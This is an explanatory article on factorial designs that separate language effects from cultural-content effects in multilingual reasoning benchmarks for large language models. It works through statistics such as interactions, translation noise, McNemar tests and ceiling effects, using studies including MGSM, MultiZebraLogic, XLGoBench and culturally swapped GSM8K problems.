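# Separating language from cultural content in tests of reasoning: factorial designs and what they have found

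## How crossing language with content separates the causes of a gap

A factorial design is an experiment that varies two or more factors and measures every combination of them. Researchers use it to study large language models because these models often score lower on a reasoning test in Amharic or Danish than on the same test in English. Such a gap can have several causes. The translation may contain errors, the model may have a weaker command of the language, or the questions may depend on names, customs and facts that the model knows less well. The remedy depends on the cause. An editor can correct a mistranslated question, but a model that reads Amharic poorly needs more training on Amharic. A developer who has only one score per language cannot tell which remedy to choose.

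Designs in this field cross the language of a question with the cultural origin of its content. Psychologists and medical researchers have long used the same layout, and most of the warnings about interpreting its results come from their statistical literature.

### One word problem in four cells

MGSM, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on which AI developers often report results, consists of 250 English school maths problems and their translations into ten languages. In one problem, a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that, so ten glasses cost $40. A researcher can write this problem in English or German and set it in Ohio or Saxony.

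| | Original content | Localized content |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | Emily buys ten glasses in Columbus, at $5 each and 60% of that for every second one | Anke buys ten glasses in Leipzig, at €5 each and 60% of that for every second one |
| **German** | Emily's purchase in Columbus, told in German | Anke's purchase in Leipzig, told in German |

Original content means the names, places, customs and assumptions of the source benchmark, which are usually American or British. Localized content has been adapted or newly written to fit another culture. Each row of the table is one language, each column is one kind of content, and each cell is a combination of the two.

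In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) index each question by the culture it is about, *i*, and the language it is asked in, *j*. For example, they ask at what age children start preschool in the United States or in China, and they ask this in both English and Chinese. They argue that earlier benchmarks treated language and culture as inseparable, even though a Spanish speaker may want to ask in Spanish how the Chinese use tea. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) also describe *MultiLoKo*, their test of local knowledge, as a 2×2 design. Earlier, *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (2023) used human and machine translations of proverbs to distinguish a "culture gap" from a language gap.

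Most multilingual tests fill only two of the four cells. A translated benchmark fills the left-hand column, with the same problems in both languages. If a model scores 90% in English and 80% in German, the drop could come from weak German, faulty translation or both. These causes can't be separated because every German problem is a translation. The test also doesn't show whether the model would lose as many points in German on German content.

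Other researchers compare an English test with one that native speakers wrote in their own language. These tests are in opposite corners of the table, so they differ in both language and content, and usually in topic and difficulty as well. *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests written from scratch for each culture drift "in scope and difficulty". For a similar reason, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), a study of moral judgements by language models, bases its main claims on changes of language within one dataset and treats differences between datasets as possibly caused by the datasets themselves.

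### Language cost, content cost and interaction

Let E stand for English and T for the target language, meaning the other language under test. Let O stand for original and L for localized content. EO is then the accuracy in English on original content, TL the accuracy in the target language on localized content, and so on. The definitions are differences between cells:

- language cost on original content = EO − TO
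- language cost on localized content = EL − TL
- content cost in English = EO − EL
- content cost in the target language = TO − TL
- interaction = (EO − TO) − (EL − TL)

A positive cost means that accuracy falls. The interaction is the amount by which the language cost differs between original and localized content. Rearranging the terms gives (EO − EL) − (TO − TL), so it is equally the amount by which the content cost differs between the two languages. Invented scores show how the quantities fit together:

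| Accuracy, % | Original content | Localized content | Content cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 90 | 86 | 4 |
| **Target language** | 80 | 81 | −1 |
| **Language cost** | 10 | 5 | Interaction: 5 |

Switching from English to the target language lowers the model's score by 10 points on original content and by 5 on localized content. Localizing the content lowers the score by 4 points in English but raises it by 1 point in the target language.

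The model's score falls 9 points from the top left cell to the bottom right. How much of that loss is attributed to language depends on which factor changes first. If language changes first, language accounts for 10 points and content for −1. If content changes first, language accounts for 5 points and content for 4. Averaging over the two orders gives a loss of 7.5 points from language and 1.5 from content. These averages add up to the total loss for any four scores, because the interaction cancels out of the sum. They are a convenient summary but can mislead. A 1.5-point loss from content looks negligible, but it is the average of a 4-point loss and a 1-point gain.

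A translated benchmark would have shown a gap of 10 here, and a comparison of an English test with a native one would have shown a gap of 9. Nobody could tell from either figure that the gap due to language is half as large when the content is local.

### Translation noise as a third factor

The interaction of 5 could reflect knowledge, since the model may have learned about local life from local texts and so answer questions about it better in the local language. It could also come from bad translations, which can produce the same pattern. Ying and colleagues call better performance when language and culture match "Cultural-Linguistic Synergy".

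*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the real German version of the glass problem mistakenly gives the discount to each *additional* glass instead of every second one. A model with perfect German would count $5 for one glass and $3 for each of the other nine, answer $32, and be marked wrong. Elsewhere in the German set, the translation omitted the "not" from a question about how many girls are not in the scouts, and changed "5 less" to "5 times less". Professional translators had produced these versions. Score changes that come from errors or unnatural wording in a translation, and not from the model's command of the language, are called translation noise.

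In the invented example, if an editor corrects the translation of the original items, the model might score 84 in that cell instead of 80. In that case, 4 of the 10 points of language cost were translation noise, and 6 remain. The content cost in the target language rises from −1 to 3, the interaction shrinks from 5 to 1, and the averaged costs become 5.5 for language and 3.5 for content. Their sum is still 9, because neither corner score has changed. The apparent advantage of localized content in the target language disappears, because it came from the poor translation of the original items.

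The four original scores could not have revealed this, because four scores can estimate only four quantities: a baseline, an effect of language, an effect of content and an interaction. Translation noise is a fifth unknown, and estimating it takes at least one more score, from a second translation of the same items into the same language. Translation quality therefore has to be a separate factor in the design. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) does this with 25 questions from PISA, the international school tests, in 43 languages and two types of translation. PISA has source texts in both English and French, so the researchers could machine-translate each into the other, which gave them a machine-translated version even of the English items. A drop in scores on those items is some evidence of how translation affects results in a language that the models handle well.

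Peter and colleagues provide a real case, in which they varied two sources of error separately. On the published MGSM data, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Some French items were wrong. In addition, the usual scoring script expected English number formats, so that it misread a French "2.000", meaning two thousand. Their scores yield the following gaps between English and French:

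| GPT-5, English minus French, points | Usual scoring script | Improved script |
|---|---|---|
| **Published questions** | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| **Corrected questions** | 11.6 | 1.2 |

With GPT-5 unchanged, the better script alone removes 10 points of the gap, and correcting the questions then removes another 6.4. For GPT OSS 20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, the same repairs cut the French gap from 13.2 points to 2.0 but the Swahili gap only from 22.0 to 18.4. The remaining Swahili gap looks like a real effect of language.

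Any estimate of translation noise depends on how the translations were repaired. Peter and colleagues looked for faulty items among those that most strong models had failed, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and repeated the process until models could solve them. They also reworded 22 of the English questions. This method favours corrections that raise scores and misses errors that models can get around by guessing. For example, one German item had changed Tuesday to Thursday, but most models still solved it.

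Translation errors lower the score in the language the items were translated into. If the items were first written in English, the errors lower the target-language score and inflate the language effect (the English score minus the target-language score). If native speakers wrote localized items in their own language and someone then translated them into English, the errors lower the English score and make the language effect look too small. Suppose a better English translation of the localized items raises their hypothetical English score from 86 to 88. The language effect on localized content is then 7 instead of 5. With both translations repaired, the language effect is 6 for the items first written in English and 7 for the localized items, so the interaction is −1 instead of 5.

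Translation noise in either translated cell increases the interaction, because these are the cells where language and culture do not match. This applies to *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026), which studied 13 languages. Its central measure, the KnowledgeGap, is an interaction: the advantage of the local language on questions about local culture, minus its advantage (usually negative) on questions that need no local knowledge. The culturally neutral questions were translated from English. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the local ones into English, then native speakers rated each item and the team kept only the good translations. This screening should remove gross errors, but the amount of noise left is unknown because the design has no second translation for comparison.

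### Entity swaps and culture-dependent questions

The glass problem moved from Columbus to Leipzig by an entity swap, in which the researcher replaces details such as names, foods and currencies but keeps the problem's logic and answer. Every localized item then has an original counterpart with the same arithmetic, so any drop in the model's score on the localized version measures the effect of the unfamiliar setting. The swap is easy with euros because 5 euros is a realistic price for a glass. In yen, the researcher would have to either keep an absurd price of 5 yen or change the numbers to make it realistic.

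A culture-dependent question is one that a person or a model cannot answer without knowledge of a particular culture. The preschool question from Ying and colleagues is culture-dependent because its answer may change with the country, even though only the country's name changes in the wording. If a model does worse on the Chinese version, it may know less about China, or the Chinese answer may be harder to determine. Questions from local exams have no matched version for another culture, so the score difference attributed to content also includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. A researcher who reports the whole score difference as the effect of culture overstates the result.

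The drop in performance due to language can be estimated more reliably, since the same question appears in both languages and its difficulty affects both scores. Zhang and colleagues use a Rasch model, a standard tool for scoring exams, which gives each question a difficulty *b* and gives the language model an ability *θ* for each set of questions in each language. The log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one) equal *θ* − *b*. Subtracting the log-odds for the same question in another language cancels *b* and leaves only the difference in ability. This lets the researchers compare the drop due to language between two sets of questions of unequal difficulty.

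The cancellation works only if a question is equally hard in every language it is translated into, and Zhang and colleagues state this assumption. A mistranslation breaks it and makes the measured ability in that language too low.

### Paired questions and uncertain interactions

Suppose that each cell of the invented example holds 200 questions. The model gets 180 of the original items right in English and 160 in the target language. As the items are the same, the researcher can compare them one at a time, which is more informative than a comparison of two percentages. On most items the model will succeed in both languages or fail in both. McNemar's test sets these aside and uses only the items with different results. If 28 items came out right only in English and 8 only in the target language, the test statistic is

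z = (28 − 8) / √(28 + 8) = 3.33.

If the two versions were equally hard for the model, a difference this large would arise less than once in a thousand tests.

When a drop is small, the choice of formula can determine whether it counts as significant. The 4-point drop due to content in English amounts to 8 questions, say 12 lost and 4 gained. The standard version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, while the exact version gives 0.077. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a compromise called mid-p, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Here it gives 0.049. In the 9,595 scenarios they calculated, the mid-p test's false-alarm rate never exceeded the nominal 5%. The exact test was so conservative that its rate barely passed 3% even with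 100 pairs. The apparent one-point gain in the target language is only 2 questions out of 200, with 17 gained and 15 lost, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Pairing can make smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that when two models score around 50% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 questions, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance, and a paired one about 8. If the researcher also averages over many answers to each question, 2 to 4 points are enough. Wang compares two models on one test, but the argument also applies to one model in two cells. Repeated answers reduce the randomness of the model's replies, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. For example, the 107,500 answers in *mmPISA-bench* still cover only 25 questions.

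McNemar's test can assess the drop in accuracy between languages for only one type of content at a time. To estimate the interaction, the researcher computes the difference of differences for each group of four matched items and takes the average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, and four versions of one problem are related. If each type of content has its own set of questions, the researcher instead combines the standard errors of the two drops.

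An interaction is usually much less certain than the language effects it is calculated from. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, explains that in a balanced design with equal variances and independent cells, the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times that of a single language effect and twice that of the averaged effect. The sixteenfold sample in the title applies when the interaction is half as large as the averaged effect. For the invented scores, where the interaction is 5 points and the averaged effect is 7.5, the sample would need to be nine times as large.

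With 24 items lost and 14 gained on the localized side, each drop in accuracy due to language has a standard error of about 3 points. If the two drops vary independently, the standard error is roughly 2.1 points for their average and 4.2 for the interaction. An average drop of 7.5 points is therefore clearly above zero, but an interaction of 5 points could easily be zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size, the researcher would need about 1,100 questions per cell, more than four times the size of MGSM. Published claims about interactions based on a few hundred items therefore call for caution.

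### Ceilings and the choice of scale

The comparisons so far use percentage points, but they could also use log-odds. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles the number of errors, and in log-odds it is as large as a fall from 60% to about 42%. Two language effects that differ greatly in percentage points may therefore be equal in log-odds, and an interaction may appear on one scale but not the other. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* includes right-or-wrong outcomes among the cases where this happens.

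Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the point with a 100 km car journey. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same increase from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Following earlier work by the psychologist Geoff Loftus, they call an interaction removable if some rescaling that preserves the order of the scores would make it disappear. Only crossover interactions, in which an effect changes direction, remain under every such rescaling.

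In the invented example, localized content at first lowers the score in English and raises it in the target language. No change of scale can remove this crossover. Once the editor has corrected the translation, localized content lowers the score by 4 points in English and 3 in the target language, and a change of scale could remove the remaining interaction. So although the choice of scale can't produce a crossover, translation noise can, and so can chance when the crossover depends on two questions.

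The average content effect of 1.5 points is the smallest of the three effects, counting the interaction as 2.5 (half of 5) to match the averages. In any 2×2 design, the smallest effect cannot be interpreted without knowing the right scale, according to *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014). A scale that stretches the distance between 80 and 81 and compresses the distance between 86 and 90 could reverse the sign of the average content effect. Log-odds do not reverse it here, but nobody has shown that log-odds are the true scale of reasoning ability either. Percentage points remain the better measure for estimating how many more wrong answers users will get. For claims about what a model can do, it seems prudent to report both percentage points and log-odds.

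Ceiling effects are the most familiar form of the problem. The 10-point drop due to language, from 90% to 80%, is the same size in log-odds as a drop from 99% to 97.8%. On 200 questions, that is a difference of two or three answers, which is too small to detect. After Peter and colleagues corrected MGSM, the strong 2025 models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98% or more in all eleven languages. Equal scores this high could mean that a model is equally able in each language, or that the questions are too easy to reveal a sizeable effect of language. Peter and colleagues expect that harder benchmarks might still show large gaps. Scores near chance also hide differences, because a model that is only guessing will show no effect of language or content. Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded every model that scored 35% or less on any of their question sets, where guessing among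 four options would give 25%.

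## Logic puzzles in Danish and English

In a zebra puzzle, several people live in a row of houses, and the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives where and who has which job, pet or drink. In *MultiZebraLogic*, Bruun and Smart (2025) generate such puzzles by computer in nine Germanic languages, including English, Danish and Faroese. The clues contain everything the solver needs, so knowledge of Denmark doesn't help with a Danish puzzle. Researchers can also make the puzzles harder to keep strong models from scoring near the maximum.

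### How the program builds a puzzle

The program starts by filling a grid with a random solution, with one row per house and one column per category. It then picks one of 14 clue types at random, such as "X lives next to Y", inserts attributes that make the clue true, and counts how many solutions are still possible. If the clue has lowered the count, the program keeps it. Once only one solution remains, the program takes out each clue in turn, in case later clues have made it redundant, and restores it only if the puzzle would otherwise have several solutions. Finally, it adds red herrings, which are statements that don't help the solver ("There are many cars on the street"), and shuffles the list.

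A poster that Bruun and Smart showed at a 2026 workshop has a small example with two houses and three categories, a 2×3 puzzle. The residents are a nurse and a police officer. One reads fantasy and the other romance, and one boulders while the other plays handball. The clues, slightly reworded, are:

1. The police officer lives to the left of the nurse.
2. The handball player doesn't live in house 2.
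3. The romance reader lives in house 2.
4. The person with glasses doesn't live in house 1.

| | Job | Books | Hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| **House 1** | police officer | fantasy | handball |
| **House 2** | nurse | romance | bouldering |

Before the first clue there are eight possible solutions, because each of the three categories can be arranged in two ways. Each of the first three clues halves the number, to four, two and then one. Clue 4 is a red herring, since glasses are not among the categories. A 4×5 puzzle, with four houses and five categories, starts with almost eight million possible solutions.

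### Three cells out of four

Bruun and Smart tested o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, on 4×5 puzzles with five red herrings each. Besides the house theme, they wrote one about *smørrebrød*, the Danish open sandwich, in which the solver works out which ingredients are on which sandwich. Each cell of the design has 100 puzzles, and a puzzle counts as solved only if the whole grid is right.

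| Share of puzzles solved by o3-mini | Houses | Open sandwiches |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | 0.40 ± 0.05 | no data |
| **Danish** | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 0.42 ± 0.05 |

On the houses theme, o3-mini scored 7 points lower in Danish than in English. In Danish, it scored 9 points higher on the sandwich theme than on the houses theme. The sandwich theme exists only in Danish, according to the project's code page, the Alexandra Institute's *Zebra Puzzles*, so nobody can compute the interaction between language and content. The results therefore cannot show whether the sandwich puzzles are easier in any language or Danish content helps only when the question is in Danish.

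Neither difference reached two standard errors, and Bruun and Smart conclude that logical reasoning appears to generalize across the two languages and the two themes. The data are too thin for that. If the scores are independent, each difference has a standard error of

√(4.9² + 4.7²) ≈ 6.8 points.

The 95% interval for the drop in score due to language then runs from −6 to 20 points, and the interval for the drop due to content runs from −22 to 4. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a drop due to language only if the true drop was about 19 points or more. It would have missed a true drop of 10 points about seven times in ten. For comparison, adding five red herrings to the Danish sandwich puzzles lowered o3-mini's score by 15 points, which only just passed the threshold.

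Bruun and Smart also report the share of individual grid entries that o3-mini got right: 67% for the English houses and 66% for both Danish themes. These scores make it less likely that using Danish greatly reduces accuracy, but the interval again extends about 11 points either way. The poster's more cautious wording, "no clear difference", is as much as the numbers support.

A better test would be easy to run, because the published dataset has 1,024 test puzzles for each language and size, all on the houses theme. Using all of them would reduce the standard error of the accuracy loss due to language to about 2 points, enough to reliably detect a loss of 6 points.

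Some of the wording was also faulty. The English puzzles used "soccer" and "football" interchangeably, so a puzzle could list soccer as a hobby and then give a clue about the person who plays football. If this confused o3-mini, the measured drop in performance from English to Danish is too small. In about 11% of the 4×5 puzzles, a red herring mentioned watching football when playing football was one of the hobbies. Bruun and Smart have since corrected both faults.

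Something other than logic may have lowered all three scores. o3-mini solved 88% of the large puzzles in ZebraLogic, an earlier English benchmark. Bruun and Smart attribute the whole difference to their red herrings, but a 15-point effect can't explain a difference of more than 40 points. The answer format may also have lowered the scores, since models had to list the attributes in a fixed order. The team has been testing a version without this rule.

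The content effect would be hard to interpret even with more data. The sandwich theme is close to an entity swap, because a solver who has never heard of smørrebrød can treat the ingredients as arbitrary labels. A content effect of zero would therefore be weak evidence of how well o3-mini reasons about Danish life. The houses theme also isn't very foreign to Denmark, since its residents play handball and some are Faroese.

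### Puzzles of adjustable length in seven languages

Even in English, accuracy on these puzzles depends heavily on their size. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports that language models without tools mostly solve over 90% of small zebra puzzles but do far worse on large ones. An accuracy gap between languages measured at one puzzle size may therefore not hold at another.

*XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on puzzle size. It contains five kinds of puzzle that a patient person could solve by repeating a simple step, and it varies the number of steps.

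| Puzzle | What the model must find | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's ledger | A merchant's wealth after each deal, from a shuffled list of deals | 100–600 deals |
| Rooms and keys | The room where a sequence of keys leads | 32–2,090 rooms |
| Rooms and keys with chance | The eight likeliest rooms after 15 keys | 9–61 rooms |
| Shortest path | The shortest chain of acquaintances between two people | 70–720 connections |
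| Tournament | The full ranking of the players, from match results | 100–400 matches |

The languages are English, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Tamil and Telugu. People and rooms have codes such as R4257 instead of names, so the puzzles have almost no cultural content. The team tested three Google models (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B) and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai. For each model, language and puzzle type, they generated 50 puzzles at each of 20 levels of complexity, which made about 140,000 prompts. Flash-Lite, the weakest model, got easier versions of three puzzle types.

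In every language, all the models scored close to 100% on the shortest puzzles and failed on the longest ones. Scores differed between languages on puzzles of intermediate length. In a puzzle about a building of about 670 rooms, Gemini 3 Flash found the right room 86% of the time in English and 32% in Hindi. In a puzzle about a ledger of about 120 deals, Flash-Lite scored 88% in English and 27% in Arabic.

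These are the widest gaps, which Jain and colleagues chose as their measure. They fit a smooth curve to the scores in each language and report the greatest distance between the English curve and the other one. This maximum is rarely zero, even when a model is equally good in both languages, and it is a poor guide to the typical gap. Flash-Lite's Arabic gap on the ledger is 61 points at its widest but 11 when averaged over all the lengths tested.

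The pattern is nonetheless too consistent to be chance. Of the 120 combinations of model, puzzle type and language, 59 show a gap that passes the team's significance test, and 58 of those favour English. The rooms-and-keys and tournament puzzles account for 35 of them, and the shortest-path puzzle for only five.

### Why the gap appears only at intermediate complexity

Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time in English and 99.8% in Telugu, and one mistake spoils the answer, its chance of a right answer in each language is the per-step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps.

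| Steps | English | Telugu | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 98% | 1 |
| 500 | 61% | 37% | 24 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7 |

In this example the model is always twice as likely to make a mistake in Telugu, but how clearly the scores show this depends on the number of steps. At 10 steps, where scores are near the ceiling, the difference is half a puzzle in a set of 50. Jain and colleagues fit a more complex curve, but it is also based on an error rate for each language.

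Equal scores on short puzzles are better evidence about the translations than about the models' ability. Jain and colleagues argue that a template with the wrong meaning would have spoiled the short puzzles too, and this seems right for gross errors. Each prompt combines only about five templates on average, and native speakers checked every template. For each puzzle type with a significant gap between languages, the team also translated the lowest-scoring language's templates back into English and retested the two Gemini models. The scores did not change significantly. This shows that the translations kept the meaning, but not that the Telugu reads naturally, because awkward Telugu may be translated back into good English.

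Gaps between languages can persist even on easy questions. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on maths problems at several levels of difficulty. It scored 67 points lower in Swahili than in English on the easiest problems, 29 points lower on medium ones and 25 points lower on hard ones. When the researchers placed a correct English translation of the question at the start of the model's reasoning, its Swahili score on the easiest problems rose from 29% to 88%. The model could do the maths but had misread the questions, which leads to wrong answers even when the solution is short.

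Whether a gap between languages grows or shrinks with difficulty thus depends on whether the language affects the model's understanding of the question or its accuracy at each reasoning step. A model that misunderstands the question loses most on easy problems, where it would otherwise have scored highest. If it understands the question but makes errors slightly more often at each step, its score drops only on long problems.

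The two patterns are harder to tell apart in a mixed set of tasks. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) generates 94 kinds of puzzle in 14 languages at adjustable difficulty. The gap between English and Korean for GPT OSS 20B was 14.4 points at the easiest of three settings, 12.5 at the next and 8.4 at the hardest. Its English score fell from 61% to 36% over the same range, which left less room for the Korean score to fall below it.

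### Tokens and the length of thinking

Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and they often need more tokens for the same sentence in Tamil or Telugu than in English. A puzzle with 300 matches is therefore longer in Tamil, and the extra length might cause the errors. Jain and colleagues note that GLM-5.1, whose token counts vary widely between languages, does not have consistently larger gaps than the other models. They call this observation preliminary and leave the question open.

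The researchers also tested whether differences in effort explain the gaps, using the length of a model's thinking before it answers as the measure of effort. If a model's gaps came from putting less effort into some languages, the languages with shorter thinking should show larger gaps. For each model and puzzle type, the researchers ranked the six languages by average thinking length and by gap size, then correlated the two rankings. Only two of the 20 correlations were significant, both for GLM-5.1, and they conclude that differences in effort cannot explain the gaps.

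That conclusion is too strong. With six languages, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the test would detect only the strongest relationships. Of the 20 correlations, 14 have the sign that the effort explanation predicts. For three of the four models, the team also had to measure the amount of thinking by counting characters, which distorts comparisons between scripts.

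Varying the reasoning effort directly is a better test, and Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) did so on a small scale in *OmnilingualGAIA2*. In their benchmark, AI agents carry out tasks in simulated email and calendar apps, in English and ten machine-translated languages. All seven models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, scored 9 to 18 points lower outside English. At the highest reasoning effort, the gap persisted "largely undiminished". The team attributes 35% of the gap to translation defects and 10% to the automatic grader, so the comparison isolates language less cleanly than a template puzzle does. Still, it suggests that more reasoning alone will not eliminate the gap.

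The language a model thinks in may matter more than how long it thinks. Jain and colleagues found that most of the models think in English whatever the language of the puzzle, but keep quoting the original. Each time they look something up in a long Hindi list, they therefore also have to translate it. A model could avoid this by translating the whole puzzle once and working from the English, but none of the four did so consistently. Unlike Kang and colleagues, the researchers did not supply a translation, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

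### Language as a cause without cultural content

Gemini 3 Flash's score drops from 86% to 32% when a description of the same building is in Hindi. Unfamiliar names and customs cannot explain the drop, and a faulty template is unlikely to. A change of language is therefore enough to cause a large gap, at least in puzzles with hundreds of steps.

Vocabulary is probably not the cause here. The chance version of the puzzle uses nearly the same words, and Gemini 3 Flash shows no significant gap on it in any language. A model that did not know the Hindi for "silver key" would fail at both versions. The main difference is that the chance version is shorter, with at most a few dozen rooms and always 15 keys. This suggests that the model has trouble finding and combining facts across a long Hindi text. However, the sample prompts for the chance version contradict themselves about whether to list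 three rooms or eight, and the contradiction takes a different form in English than in the other languages. If the real prompts did the same, they could have hidden a gap.

English has no built-in advantage either. At one length of the shortest-path puzzle, GLM-5.1 scored 71% in Chinese and 45% in English. Jain and colleagues link this gap to the emphasis on Chinese in the model's training. But the model also did slightly better on that puzzle in each of the other five languages than in English, so a weak English result may explain part of the gap.

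The team left the instructions about method and answer format in English in the non-English prompts, so that a model would not lose points for misreading them. A Tamil prompt therefore switches between two languages, unlike an English one. This switching may cause part of the measured drop in performance, and a version entirely in Tamil would be needed to find out how much. Someone who writes only in Tamil would avoid any loss from switching, but the model might misread their instructions, a risk this design removes.

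## English maths problems with names, foods and money from other countries

Researchers can use zebra puzzles to isolate the effect of language because the puzzles' content hardly matters. Other researchers isolate the effect of content by keeping every question in English and changing only the setting. This fills the top row of the 2×2 table and shows how much the change in content lowers scores in English. Most of them start from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems in English that is also the source of MGSM. The problems are full of American names, dollars and chocolate bars, all of which a researcher can replace without changing the arithmetic.

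### Swapping the details in 1,198 problems

Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, adapted the GSM8K test problems to Pakistan, Moldova, Somalia, Haiti, Suriname and the Solomon Islands. They chose Pakistan because they know it first-hand. The others are relatively poor countries that may appear little in the models' training data, one from each inhabited continent besides Asia.

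GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, replaced each cultural detail in the 1,319 test problems with a placeholder for its type. It found nothing to replace in 121 problems, which left 1,198 problems and 54 types of detail. The team compiled a dictionary for each country from Wikipedia, local websites and blogs. A script filled each placeholder from the country's dictionary and used the same replacement whenever a detail recurred within a problem.

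In one original problem, Lisa sells three and a half boxes of chocolate bars and Peter sells four and a half. Together they sell 64 bars, so each box holds 8. In the Pakistani version, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell 64 "Sai bhaji" in the same number of boxes.

Two of the researchers checked GPT-4o's initial work on 130 problems. One judged that it had marked every detail correctly in 74% of them, and the other in 79%. The team then revised the instructions and corrected the whole set in several rounds. People's names appear in 87% of the problems, currency signs in 32% and foods in 11%, so changing the culture mostly means changing names.

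Fourteen models from 2024 and early 2025 answered every problem three times. A model got credit for a problem only if all three answers were right. This strict scoring magnifies small declines. A model with a 98% chance of getting each answer right will get three in a row right 94.1% of the time, and one with a 97% chance will do so 91.3% of the time. A loss of one point per answer thus becomes a loss of almost three. (The magnification is smaller when a model fails consistently on the same problems.)

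The table shows nine of the models. The last column gives the number of countries, out of six, with a p-value below 0.05 on McNemar's test.

| Model | Score on originals, % | Average drop, points | Largest drop, points | Countries with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 0.7 | 1.1 (Pakistan) | 0 |
| Mistral Saba | 87 | 0.8 | 1.3 (Moldova) | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 1.3 | 2.0 (Pakistan) | 3 |
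| DeepSeek V3 | 92 | 2.2 | 3.0 (Solomon Islands) | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94 | 2.3 | 2.9 (Pakistan) | 6 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 77 | 2.8 | 6.3 (Solomon Islands) | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91 | 3.2 | 3.8 (Moldova) | 6 |
| Mistral Large | 92 | 3.2 | 4.6 (Somalia) | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 4.5 | 5.9 (Somalia) | 6 |

Across all 14 models and six countries, the average drop is 2.2 points. Karim and colleagues give the range as 0.3 to 5.9 points in their summary, but in their detailed results Phi-3 Medium lost 6.3 points on the Solomon Islands version. All 84 comparisons show a drop, and 51 of the drops are significant. The comparisons are not independent, because all six for a given model use the same answers to the original problems. If a model happened to do well on those, all six of its drops would be too large. Even so, a drop this consistent across 14 models is good evidence that the swapped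 problems are harder for them.

The net drops combine many changes in both directions. On the Somali version, Llama 3.1 8B failed 185 problems that it had solved in the original and solved 114 that it had failed. Which model looks most sensitive also depends on the scale. Llama's fall from 64% to 58% is about twice as large in percentage points as Gemini 2.0 Flash's fall from 94% to 91%, but Gemini's is larger in log-odds.

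### Errors about money and family

Karim and colleagues also used a language model to sort 18,887 wrong answers by type of error, and checked 50 of its decisions by hand. Mathematical reasoning errors made up 54.7% and calculation errors 34.5%. Misunderstood family relationships made up only 4.5%, and mistakes about currencies or units 4.0%. The researchers take this as a sign that changing a problem's cultural content disrupts reasoning in general.

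However, most of these errors would have happened anyway. The models made about 2,320 errors on the original problems and an average of 2,760 on each country's version. Of the roughly 440 additional errors, about 190 concern currencies or family relationships. Errors plainly about the swapped details therefore make up 8.5% of the total but more than 40% of the increase.

Both figures are rough. The language model that sorted the errors found no currency or unit mistakes on the original problems, perhaps because it did not look for them when the currency was dollars. The published breakdown also lists 3,276 errors for Llama 3.1 70B, although that model's accuracy implies only about 1,000.

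Another of the team's analyses has a similar weakness, because it pools the errors on all versions of the problems, including the originals. Problems that mention money or commerce make up 35% of the set but account for 45% of the errors, while problems that mention people are no more error-prone than the rest. Foreign currencies may confuse the models more than foreign names do, or sums about money may be harder in any currency.

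### Mistral Saba and familiarity with Pakistan

Karim and colleagues conclude that cultural familiarity can improve performance in maths. They point to Mistral Saba, which Mistral trained on text from the Middle East and South Asia. It scored 87% on both the original problems and the Pakistani versions, while most of the other models lost 2 points or more on the Pakistani versions.

The data hardly support this. Saba lost 48 problems in the Pakistani version and gained 45, a net loss of three. Its net loss was four in the Haitian version, though nothing suggests that its training data include much about Haiti, and 14 in the version for Somalia, which has closer ties to the Middle East. The standard error is about 0.8 points, or 10 problems, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Saba was steady on all six versions, but so was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no regional specialization.

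### Five regions and five ways of asking

An earlier study, *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025), adapted all 1,319 test problems to India, China, Japan, Korea and a mixture of four African countries. Gemini 1.5 Flash made the templates and GPT-4o-mini chose the replacements. Three Indian graduate students then checked that the numbers and logic were unchanged and that the replacements suited the culture. They could presumably judge the Indian names better than the Korean or Tanzanian ones.

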